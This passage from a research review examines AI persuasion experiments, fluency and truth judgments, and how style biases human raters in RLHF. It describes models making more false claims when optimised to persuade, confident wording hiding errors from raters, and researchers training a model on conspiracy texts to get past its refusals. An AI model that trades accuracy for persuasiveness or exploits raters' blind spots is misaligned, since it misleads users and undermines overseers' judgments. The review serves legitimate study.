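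An assistant could lose its calibration in a similar way. Suppose a developer trains it to state its uncertainty when it answers short factual questions. If a user then asks for a 2,000-word essay in the style of a great columnist, it might revert to imitating the essays it saw in pretraining, which seldom indicate how likely their claims are to be true. A calibration test made up of short questions would not detect this.

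## What makes a model persuasive, and what does it cost in accuracy?

Language models persuade people mostly by making many factual claims that support their side. Some methods that make a model more persuasive also make it less accurate, but larger models tend to be both more persuasive and more accurate. None of the experiments on AI persuasion described here compared good prose with bad. In the closest test, researchers asked models to persuade by telling stories, which worked no better than asking them to be persuasive.

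### The 2025 experiments

Most of the evidence comes from three experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2025. The experiments included 76,977 UK adults, most of whom talked with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The smallest model had half a billion parameters, and the largest included GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced at the time.

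To measure accuracy, the researchers used GPT-4o to pick out the checkable claims and a version with web search to rate each one from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did. On a sample of 198 messages, these ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average ratings of two professional fact-checkers. A model that cited only the studies favouring its side would still get a high score, as long as it described them correctly. The ratings also don't reflect how certain the model sounded, so the experiments didn't measure calibration.

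Instead of having a conversation, some participants read a single 200-word message, which is closer to reading an essay. Messages by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and conversations with it moved opinion by 2.9 points more. Among the people who came back a month later, the remaining effects were 3.0 points for the message and 3.2 for the conversation, so the advantage of conversation may not last.

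### Facts, stories and debating techniques

In each conversation, the researchers randomly gave the model one of eight prompts. The basic prompt only asked it to be as persuasive as possible, and the others also described a strategy. The table shows how much further each prompt moved opinion than the basic one did, in percentage points, and how many checkable claims the models made per conversation in the third experiment:

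| Prompt | Effect, all experiments | Effect, third experiment | Claims, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information: give facts and evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Mixture of all the strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate: argue like a professional advocate | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Norms: show that other people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
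| Basic | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing: appeal to the person's values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing: listen first, then persuade | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

The information prompt worked best. Models given this prompt moved opinion by 10.60 points compared with the control group, while models given the basic prompt moved it by 8.34.

The storytelling prompt comes closest to testing what a model might learn from novels and magazine features. The researchers asked models to open with a short story about a sympathetic person, add memorable emotional details, build conflict and resolution, and include facts naturally. On average, this made no difference to persuasiveness, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a benefit of more than about half a point.

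That counts against the idea that narrative is a powerful tool for AI persuasion, but it is weak evidence about polished prose. The researchers varied whether each model told stories, but its writing ability was the same whatever the prompt. A story that GPT-4o makes up in a chat about tax policy is also very different from the work of a skilled journalist.

The debate prompt provides better evidence that rhetoric persuades. The researchers asked models to combine techniques such as metaphor and appeals to authority, history or national greatness, and to rebut the other person's points. In the first set of conversations, the debate prompt beat the basic one by 1.97 points, compared with 1.41 for the information prompt, even though models made only 5.7 claims per conversation with the debate prompt and 8.9 with the information prompt. But the suggested techniques also included cost-benefit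 analysis and comparisons between countries, which supply facts. In every set of conversations, models made at least about twice as many claims with the debate prompt as with the basic one.

Across the eight prompts, the number of claims had a correlation of 0.77 with persuasion, and each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more opinion change. With so few prompts, the correlation is very uncertain (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99). The per-claim estimate also fits some prompts poorly. In the third experiment, the information prompt added 17.5 claims to the basic prompt's 4.3. The estimate predicts a gain of about 5 points from those extra claims, but the gain was only 2.8. The norms prompt added nearly eight claims and made the models slightly less persuasive. A claim about what most people think may be less persuasive than a claim about what a policy would cost.

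Besides changing the number of claims, the information prompt may have led models to write in a more confident style, because it described their main tool as new information "presented clearly and authoritatively".

### When accuracy falls and when it doesn't

Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that where prompting and post-training made models more persuasive, they also systematically made them less accurate. That is too strong as a general rule. The table shows how several changes affected persuasion and the share of accurate claims, both in percentage points. An asterisk marks a change small enough to be chance:

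| Change | Persuasion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the pretraining compute, same post-training | +1.83 | +5.02 |
| Qwen1.5-72B with its developer's post-training instead of the researchers' | +2.42 | +8.66 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26* | +4.89 |
| Reward-model selection, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Reward-model selection, commercial models in the third experiment | +0.80 | −0.30* |
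| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Information prompt for GPT-4.5 in the third experiment | +5.02 | −9.85 |

Only the first row concerns pretraining. The researchers gave ten open models, ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, identical post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. The smallest moved opinion by 1.2 points and 40% of its claims were accurate, compared with 8.7 points and 74% for the largest. Pretraining can therefore make a model more persuasive after post-training without making it less accurate. But these models differed mainly in size and amount of training text, so the comparison can't show whether a larger share of books would have the same effect.

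Persuasion and accuracy also rose together in two versions of Qwen1.5-72B that had the same pretraining. The version with its developer's own post-training was both more persuasive and more accurate than the version with the researchers' simpler post-training. By contrast, the newer of two GPT-4o versions was much more persuasive than the older one but made false claims about twice as often. OpenAI doesn't disclose what it changed between them.

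In reward-model selection, a language model writes at least 12 replies at each turn, and a reward model picks the one most likely to persuade. The researchers built the reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each person's opinion would move. This method made Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The reward model wasn't trained to favor accuracy, so the 2.22-point loss in accuracy is unsurprising, and it could have been larger.

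Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations had the opposite result, making the open models more accurate but not clearly more persuasive. The researchers predicted each person's final opinion in the first experiment from their starting opinion and other characteristics, then trained the models to imitate about 9,000 conversations in which people had moved further than predicted. The training set excluded conversations with the smaller, less persuasive models, so the open models may have become more accurate by imitating GPT-4o and other strong models, which handled facts more carefully. Noise in the selection may explain why persuasion didn't clearly improve. How far a person's opinion moves in one conversation depends on many things besides the model's arguments, so the chosen conversations may have been only slightly more persuasive than average.

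### Why more claims mean more false ones

Models lost the most accuracy when they made the most claims. With the information prompt, the older GPT-4o went from 3 claims per conversation to 11, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 84%. The newer GPT-4o went from 9 claims to 28, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. Grok-3 went from 13 to 35, and its accuracy fell from 73% to 45%.

One plausible explanation is that inaccuracy is a side effect of making so many claims, because a model uses the best-known facts first. By its twentieth claim about rent control, it may have to use an obscure statistic, and Kalai and Vempala's theorem implies that models will often make up facts that were rare in their training text.

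Two further results fit this explanation. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information as well as real facts, it became 0.73 points less persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a weak test of whether lies persuade, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. Across all the conditions in the third experiment, each extra accurate claim was associated with about 0.31 points more persuasion, and each extra inaccurate claim with almost none.

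If false claims add nothing, a developer could remove them without making the model less persuasive. That would take deliberate effort, because optimizing only for persuasion will produce the false claims anyway. The researchers estimated what would happen if a campaign combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training. Opinion would move by 15.9 points, about 70% more than the 9.4 points in the average condition. The model would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven false claims, more than seven times as many as in the average condition.

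### Fine-tuning on written arguments

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* seems to contradict the finding that fine-tuning doesn't increase persuasion. Its researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on short written arguments and then had it write texts on ten divisive American issues. The 835 participants read one text on each issue and reported their opinions before and after. The mean opinion change on the study's scale was:

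| Text | Mean opinion change |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Model trained on conspiracy texts | 0.103 |
| Same model, then trained on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| Same model, then also trained on preferred arguments | 0.185 |

The rise from 0.103 to 0.178 is the 0.3 standard deviation gain mentioned earlier. This experiment bears more directly on polished prose than Hackenburg's fine-tuning does, because its model learned from written arguments and people read finished texts.

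Some of the gain may have come from undoing the effects of earlier training on conspiracy texts. The original model refused requests to write persuasively, even after a procedure meant to remove its refusals, so the researchers first trained it on web pages promoting conspiracy theories, which made it comply. That training probably made it argue badly, and further training on almost any competent arguments might then have made it more convincing. The researchers could not rule this out because they had no group that read texts by a model trained on persuasive arguments alone. Hackenburg and colleagues started from models trained on ordinary helpful conversations, which had less lost ability to regain.

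The result for GPT-4 is another reason for caution. GPT-4 was prompted to persuade and tailored its texts to each reader, but they had no more effect than neutral text. In Hackenburg's experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by about 6 points, so the texts, issues or measure in the smaller study may have been unusual. The smaller study also didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the more persuasive model made more false claims.

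The two results are compatible if fine-tuning helps a model that argues badly but does little for one that already argues well. In that case, training on more persuasive writing would probably do little to make a large commercial model more persuasive.

### Paid persuaders and the language of certainty

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured how persuasion changed people's accuracy by using quiz questions, which, unlike political opinions, have right and wrong answers. In their main experiment, 888 people answered ten questions each and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

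Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's lead was largest when it argued for the wrong answer, at 45.7% compared with 35.4%. The effect on quiz takers' accuracy was:

| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer (%) | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0 | 62.4 |
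| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4 | 55.1 |

People working alone got 70.2% right. From these figures, human persuaders would help quiz takers overall if they argued for the right answer more than half the time. Claude would have to do so more than 55% of the time, because it lowered accuracy more when it argued for wrong answers than it raised accuracy when it argued for right ones. People might trust a persuader more if it was usually right, so the real threshold could differ. Persuasiveness and accuracy still need to rise together, because the more persuasive a model is, the more its readers' beliefs depend on whether it is right.

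Liu and colleagues also looked for features of the writing that could explain Claude's success. Its messages averaged 70 words and the humans' 14. Its sentences were twice as long, and it used about seven times as many difficult words. The researchers counted three kinds of expression that show how sure a writer is:

- hedges, such as "maybe" and "probably"
- boosters, which strengthen a statement, such as "deeply"
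- maximizers, which express complete certainty or degree, such as "completely" and "totally"

Claude used maximizers more often than the humans did, and quiz takers were more likely to go along with persuaders who used them. When the researchers analysed several features of the writing together, maximizers accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's roughly 8-point lead. Claude also hedged less than the humans, but hedging made no clear difference to whether quiz takers went along with a persuader.

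This is the most direct evidence here that expressed confidence persuades people, but it is weak. The analysis was exploratory, and it counted words without considering how the writer used them, so "completely" would count as a maximizer in both "completely wrong" and "I'm not completely sure." The number of words may have mattered more than expressed confidence. The analysis attributed 4.8 points of Claude's lead to the number of words, but with so much uncertainty that the true figure could be zero.

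In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 used maximizers even more often than Claude, and their use was again associated with greater persuasive success. But this confident wording did not make DeepSeek clearly more persuasive than the humans overall.

If people accept an argument that contains "probably" as readily as one that doesn't, as the result for hedges suggests, a developer could train a model to mark its uncertain claims without making it less persuasive. A model that never claimed to be completely certain might be slightly less persuasive. RLHF could still push models towards claiming complete certainty if raters prefer assertive answers.

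People also became warier of the models with experience. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders on the first question, and its lead shrank by about a point with each question after that. Its success rate fell by about 1.6 points per question when it argued for the wrong answer, but by less than half a point when it argued for the right one, and that smaller drop could be chance. After quiz takers had remained at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, the share of its arguments they accepted fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Quiz takers did not lose trust in human persuaders in this way. This wariness protects people only if they already know some of the answers, so it would help much less on a subject they came to the model to learn about.

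### Rhetorical skill among humans

Comparing more and less skilled human persuaders is another way to estimate what rhetoric is worth. In their four experiments of 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 18,978 conversations between 6,923 people and a range of human and AI persuaders, including recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The effects on opinion in the first experiment were:

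| Persuader | Effect on opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Online workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had an average of nearly nine years of competitive experience, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. They did only 1.1 points better than the tournament's best performers, who had no such preparation, and that gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the two estimates. Training in rhetoric seems to add little to a natural talent for persuasion, at least in text chats. Some kind of skill clearly matters, because the best online workers did 2.5 points better than ordinary ones.

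The AI was more persuasive than coached debaters when it used the information prompt and wrote far more than they could, but its lead disappeared once the researchers limited it to human length and speed. The limited AI kept people talking for more turns, but the debaters wrote longer messages, so each side wrote roughly 300 words per conversation. At that length, the AI had no overall advantage from fluency, choice of facts or anything else, with an uncertainty of about 1.7 points in either direction. The debaters were good writers too, so this doesn't show that fluency is useless, but it makes it unlikely that current models can write more persuasive prose than skilled people can at the same length.

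Readers who knew less about the issue were somewhat easier for the AI to win over. It led human persuaders by 7.0 points among people at the 25th percentile of knowledge and by 5.4 points among those at the 75th. The less informed readers are also the least able to notice a false claim. AI influenced behaviour too, and in the last experiment it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for the charity Save the Children.

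### What the number of claims leaves unexplained

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the number of claims a model made accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among models with commercial post-training. Style could explain the rest, but so could better arguments, better-chosen facts or closer attention to what the other person had said.

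Reward-model selection made the open models 2.32 points more persuasive and added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 points of that gain. Roughly 85% of it must have come from something else, unless the extra claims were unusually good. The reward model chose between replies that the same model had written to the same message, and those replies differed in wording and tone as well as in argument. Style could therefore explain much of the gain, but this result doesn't show that it does.

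Comparing the commercial models leads to a similar conclusion. These are the results for the third experiment with the information prompt:

| Model | Claims | Accurate (%) | Persuasion (points) | "I feel like I learned a lot" (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 10.9 | 84 | 10.4 | 72 |
| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 | 72 | 15.5 | 79 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 27.8 | 62 | 15.4 | 80 |
| Grok-3 | 35.3 | 45 | 11.8 | 75 |

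Grok-3 made by far the most claims but was much less persuasive than GPT-4.5. Its false claims don't fully explain this, because it made about as many accurate claims as GPT-4.5, around 16 per conversation. People may have noticed some of the false claims and stopped trusting it, as the quiz takers did with Claude. Or it may have presented its facts badly, or made so many claims that people missed the good ones.

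Across the eight prompts, persuasion correlated more strongly with how much people felt they had learned (0.90) than with the number of claims (0.77). This feeling would also account for a little over half of the gain from reward-model selection. It could be partly a result of persuasion, since people who have just changed their minds may conclude that they learned something. But if it helps cause persuasion, style could affect persuasion even when the facts stay the same, because a clear and fluent explanation could leave people feeling that they had learned more than they had.

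These results suggest that books and journalism in pretraining are more likely to make a model persuasive through their facts than through their polished prose. In the Norwegian experiment, fine-tuning replaced most of what such text added to a model's language but none of what it added to its knowledge, so any lasting gain in persuasiveness would probably come from having more facts to cite. Those facts could also make the model more accurate, provided nobody then pushed it to make more claims than it could support.

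## Do human judges mistake good prose for truth?

Human judges sometimes mistake good prose for truth, but confident wording and length seem to mislead them more than smooth writing. Making a sentence easier to read has little or no effect on whether people believe it. Crowdworkers, who earn small sums online for tasks such as checking model answers, miss most factual errors, and they miss more when an answer is worded confidently.

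### Why ease might feel like truth

Psychologists' standard explanation for why good prose might mislead is that statements that are easy to process feel familiar, and people take that feeling as a sign of truth. This is often sensible, because people tend to meet true statements more often than false ones. It goes wrong when a statement is easy to process for reasons unrelated to truth, such as repetition.

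Most of the evidence comes from experiments on repetition. People read trivia statements that they are unlikely to know the truth of, then rate how true the statements in a second list are, which mixes some of the same statements with new ones. They tend to rate the repeated ones as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for small studies that go unpublished when they find nothing. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would be rated truer than a new one about 60% of the time.

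A rival theory holds that repetition makes a claim more believable by strengthening the links in memory between the things the claim mentions, rather than by making it easier to process. If that is the whole explanation, writing a claim smoothly might not make it more believable.

Repetition itself matters for model output. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.63 when the second statement paraphrased the first and 0.36 when it used the same words, though they had only 16 results for paraphrases and the difference could be due to chance. An essay might gain some credibility by restating its thesis several times, although these experiments used single statements. Popular misconceptions are a bigger worry, because a model that learned one from widely read essays would be repeating something its readers had probably seen before.

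### Does easier wording make a claim seem truer?

*Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) is the classic test of whether statements seem truer when they are easier to read, without being repeated. Reber and Schwarz showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen, some in colors that stood out and others in paler colors. The students judged the more visible statements true more often, but the effect was only about 0.13 standard deviations, roughly a third of the effect of repetition.

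The effect of easier-to-read text on judgments of truth may be smaller than earlier estimates suggest. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) report two online experiments in which people read statements faster when the text had high contrast, but did not rate them as truer. When Aktepe and Heck pooled their results with earlier ones, the effect of contrast looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

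Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, argue that ease of reading matters mostly when it differs from what the reader expects. If so, a rater who compares a smooth answer with a clumsy one would be more likely to mistake good prose for truth than a user whose assistant always writes smoothly. But Aktepe and Heck also tested sudden switches from hard to easy text, and these made no difference either.

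Experiments that change the wording test writing style more directly than those that change color. Schmidt and Heck (2024), in *The relevance of syntactic complexity for truth judgments*, wrote each trivia statement in a simple and a complex form. In their first two experiments, people read the complex versions more slowly but believed them just as often. In the third, which used improved statements of equal length, people believed the simple versions slightly more.

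Writing teachers also recommend concrete words over abstract ones, and an early study found that concrete statements seemed truer. When Henderson and colleagues repeated the study, they found effects of 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations, both too small to distinguish from zero.

There is better evidence that familiar phrasing makes claims more believable. Some numbers follow expressions such as "more than" much more often than others do. Zhang and Schwarz found that people were more likely to believe a new numerical claim if its wording followed these patterns, even when they knew the number was arbitrary and based on their own zip code. A language model learns which words usually go together, so its false claims will often use familiar phrases. But this applies more to ordinary phrasing than to fine writing. Good editors cut stock phrases, so training on more polished prose could even weaken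 the effect.

### Long words and fluent lecturers

Skilled prose can be hard to read. An admired essayist may use long sentences and rare words, and many students imitate this style. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) reports that 86% of 110 Stanford undergraduates surveyed admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent.

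His experiments suggest that this backfires. In the first, he replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives in graduate-school application essays with their longest synonyms from a thesaurus. Readers gave the original essays an average of 0.67 and the altered ones −2.1, on a scale from −7 for a confident rejection to 7 for a confident acceptance. In another, readers rated Descartes's intelligence at 6.5 out of 7 after reading a simple translation of his work and 5.6 after reading a more complex one. Replacing the long words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones raised the rating of its author's intelligence from 4.3 to 4.8.

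Oppenheimer's evidence is weaker than it looks. Each experiment had between 27 and 85 participants, and the test statistics for the first two imply p-values of about 0.09 and 0.06, although he reports both as below 0.05. He also asked whether the author seemed intelligent or deserved admission, not whether a claim was true. Still, his results are a good reason to distinguish polished prose from prose that is easy to read. If ease of reading makes text more credible, ornate prose should make it less credible.

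Fluency might also affect how much people think they have learned. This matters because, in Hackenburg's political conversations, the prompts that left people feeling they had learned more also changed their opinions more. In *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning*, students watched the same instructor lecture either fluently, with gestures, movement and natural pauses, or hunched over a podium, reading from notes in a monotone. Those who saw the fluent lecture thought they had learned more but did no better on a memory test, either immediately or a day later. Carpenter, Wilford, Kornell and Mullaney had found the same pattern in 2013.

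Later experiments complicate the 2013 finding. Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020) repeated that study three times in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*. Students again thought they had learned more from the fluent lecturer, and they had in fact learned more. Carpenter, in *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors*, found that students rated a fluent instructor more highly but were no more confident overall in what they had learned. The students most at risk of overconfidence were those who based their confidence on the instructor.

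Some of the extra confidence that a clear explanation produces can therefore be justified. But these were spoken lectures with accurate content. Students who learn more from a clear lecturer would presumably also learn false claims more thoroughly.

### When readers correct for fluency

People can stop relying on how easily a text reads when they see that something irrelevant is affecting it. In Oppenheimer's last experiment, 27 students read an essay printed either normally or by a printer low on toner. The faint copy was harder to read, yet its readers rated the author's intelligence at 5.0, compared with 4.0 for the normal copy. Oppenheimer thinks they blamed the printer for the difficulty and overcorrected. In an earlier experiment, by contrast, an unusual font had lowered ratings.

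People can also learn from experience to distrust statements that are easy to process. In the experiments in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, people first practiced on statements where the easy ones tended to be false. Afterward, they judged repeated statements as less true than new ones. Like the quiz takers who grew warier of Claude, users might learn the same lesson if they often find out that a fluent assistant was wrong.

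Other protections work less well than one might expect. The repetition effect persists even when people know the relevant facts or have a financial incentive to be accurate. In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, neither a warning that some statements might be false nor the time participants had to judge each statement made a reliable difference. In some sets of statements, people find "more than" comparisons more credible than "less than" ones, and in *More is easier*, telling them not to judge by how easily a sentence reads had no meaningful effect. Making text harder to read isn't dependable either. One early study found that people reasoned better about problems in a difficult font, but *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* notes that this has been hard to replicate.

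Judging a statement's truth at the first reading greatly reduces the effect of later repetition on how true it seems. When participants did this, the effect was only 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task instead and 0.47 when they simply read the statements. The protection seems to wear off after about two days.

Specific information that a statement is false, such as a correction or an unreliable source, can reverse the effect of repetition. Even a phrase such as "it is unlikely that" made repeated statements seem less true than new ones, by 0.57 standard deviations, though this estimate comes from only seven results. In the quiz experiment, hedging made no clear difference to how often people accepted an argument, but a hedge such as "probably" still means that a claim is likely to be true, whereas "it is unlikely that" means that it is likely to be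 false.

### Confident answers and missed errors

Judging a model's answer is harder than rating a line of trivia, because the answer may contain many claims and the judge has other qualities to consider. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how tone affects these judgments. The researchers had five models, all now old, summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. They used hidden instructions to ask for assertive or cautious writing, or for complex or simple language. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves.

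The table shows how many answers each group marked as containing a factual error, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request:

| Instruction to the model | Marked by crowdworkers (%) | Marked by researchers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 |

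The crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, while the researchers found about twice as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones. For every error the crowdworkers marked, the researchers marked about eleven in the assertive answers but fewer than two in the cautious ones.

The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair must have taken less than three minutes. In that time, they had to look for seven kinds of error in both answers.

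The crowdworkers' bias is clearer than the difference in the models' real error rates. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so their figures of 12.5% and 24.6% could differ by chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing.

The instructions also changed more than expressed confidence. The assertive models were told to be persuasive as well, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The result shows that an authoritative manner can hide errors, but not how much of this comes from words of certainty. Sophisticated style alone doesn't seem to explain the effect, because crowdworkers marked errors at almost the same rate in simple and complex answers.

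Part of the problem may be that people let their overall impression of an answer influence their judgments of its details. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different request. The crowdworkers were told that being off topic doesn't make an answer's facts any less true, but they still marked these answers as false more often. The same habit could lead people to find fewer errors in an assertive answer if its tone makes a good impression.

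Overall quality ratings were even less sensitive to facts. A separate group of crowdworkers scored answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors mattered much less. Quality ratings correlated with both assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). The correlation with complexity seems to contradict Oppenheimer, but his long words were needless, whereas a technical term in a model's answer may be the right one. We also can't tell from these correlations whether assertiveness raised the scores or good answers came across as more assertive.

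People who had looked for specific errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely. This fits the finding that an early truth judgment weakens the repetition effect. Asking raters about accuracy before asking which answer they prefer should therefore help, though they will still miss errors they don't have time to find.

### Longer explanations

The length of an explanation also affects people's confidence in an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people how likely it was that a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were right. People tended to overestimate the model's accuracy when they saw its default explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

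The researchers distinguish two problems (UC Irvine, 2025). The calibration gap is the difference between how reliable a model's answers are and how reliable people think they are. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model and its users can separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right and users are 85% confident in every answer. They overestimate its accuracy by 15 points and can't tell which answers to check. If they were 95% confident in the right answers and 62% confident in the wrong ones, their average confidence would still be about 85%, but they would know which answers to check first.

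Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. So readers respond to expressed confidence, which can help them as well as mislead them. The remedy depends on the model's internal confidence being reasonably well calibrated, and post-training can damage that calibration.

In Hosking's experiments, raters also preferred longer answers, up to the point where repetition became a problem. A longer answer may contain more useful information, but length can also win approval for an answer with errors. Kabir and colleagues, cited in Hosking's paper, found that 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions contained errors, yet people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time. The researchers attributed this partly to ChatGPT's wordy style.

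### Persuasive explanations of similar length

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, come closer to testing style alone. Their 320 participants each made 20 predictions about real people, either whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. Some participants got no explanation of the prediction, while others read one in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations in the three styles had similar average length and reading difficulty.

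More persuasive explanations didn't clearly change the accuracy of people's decisions, though the researchers had predicted they would reduce it. People followed the model's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. Somewhat persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect. Reliance dropped back with extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because people distrusted the exaggerated language.

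Since the model was right more often than wrong, following it more should have improved accuracy. It didn't, and an exploratory analysis suggests this was because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. For a model that is right 70% of the time, accuracy stays the same if people follow its right predictions 3 percentage points more often and its wrong ones 7 points more often. The explanations seem to have made people trust the model more without helping them tell right predictions from wrong ones.

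Persuasive style may also have done some harm. About 31% of people who saw no explanation or a neutral one were more accurate than the model, compared with 23% of those who read persuasive explanations, though this difference could be due to chance. People also took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations.

On this evidence, having an explanation at all matters more than how persuasively the model writes it. But the participants found out after each decision whether they had been right, which may have taught them to discount the rhetoric. People who ask a chatbot for advice seldom get such quick feedback. The task also gave participants the relevant facts in a table, whereas a reader of an essay often has only the facts the essay supplies.

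### Experts and model judges

Careful checking clearly helps. Hosking and colleagues found nearly five times as many factual errors as the crowdworkers did in answers written without special instructions, and they also found more in assertive answers. But they were experts only in that they knew the task well and worked carefully. Knowing the subject might not be enough for a rater in a hurry, since relevant knowledge doesn't stop repetition from making claims seem truer.

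Specialists may also respond to style differently. Oppenheimer suggests that they would find their own field's jargon easy to read and might take its absence as a sign that the author is an outsider. If so, a model could impress them with technical vocabulary that would put off a general reader.

Language models that judge text also show some bias towards style. In Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's test, a Wikipedia-like style was enough to raise the educational scores. Good writing may also have raised the knowledge scores in the CuraWeb ratings, much as an overall impression seems to have swayed Hosking's crowdworkers. Neither Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz nor the CuraWeb study tested whether a model judge overlooks a false claim because the claim sounds certain.

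How a developer uses a model judge probably matters as much as which model it is. The automated fact-checking in Hackenburg's persuasion experiments rated each claim separately, and it agreed well with professional fact-checkers. A judge given one claim at a time is exposed to little of the surrounding style, and the length of the whole text should not affect its ratings.

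## What does this mean for oversight by human raters?

Human raters tend to reward good prose when they can't check the content, so their ratings can make a model's writing more polished without making its answers more accurate. Showing raters evidence for individual claims helps, and so does having a second model argue against the first, but neither works in every case. Other remedies cost less but have less evidence behind them.

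### How raters reward polish

After pretraining, a model can write in many styles. People then rank its answers, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes as still the dominant way to align models with human goals. When raters can't tell which answer is right, they are likely to choose the one that reads better. The reward model learns that preference, and RLHF makes the style more common in the answers the next raters see. A developer who also weights pretraining text by style in effect rewards the same style before raters see any answers.

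In an invented example, every pair contains a right answer and a wrong one, and one of the two is better written. Raters can check 60% of the pairs, and there they always choose the right answer. In the other 40%, they choose the better-written one. If the better-written answer is right in a share q of all pairs, checkable or not, then

share of pairs in which raters choose the right answer = 0.6 + 0.4q

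share of pairs in which the better-written answer wins = 0.6q + 0.4

| Better-written answer is right | Raters choose the right answer | Better-written answer wins | Raters choose the right answer if all answers are equally polished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 88% | 82% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| 30% | 72% | 58% | 80% |

When all answers are equally polished, raters have to guess in the 40% of pairs they can't check, so they choose correctly 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of the time. If polish used to be a sign of accuracy, losing that cue lowers the raters' accuracy from 88% to 80%, even though no answer has become less accurate. If the more polished answers used to be less accurate, raters choose correctly more often than before.

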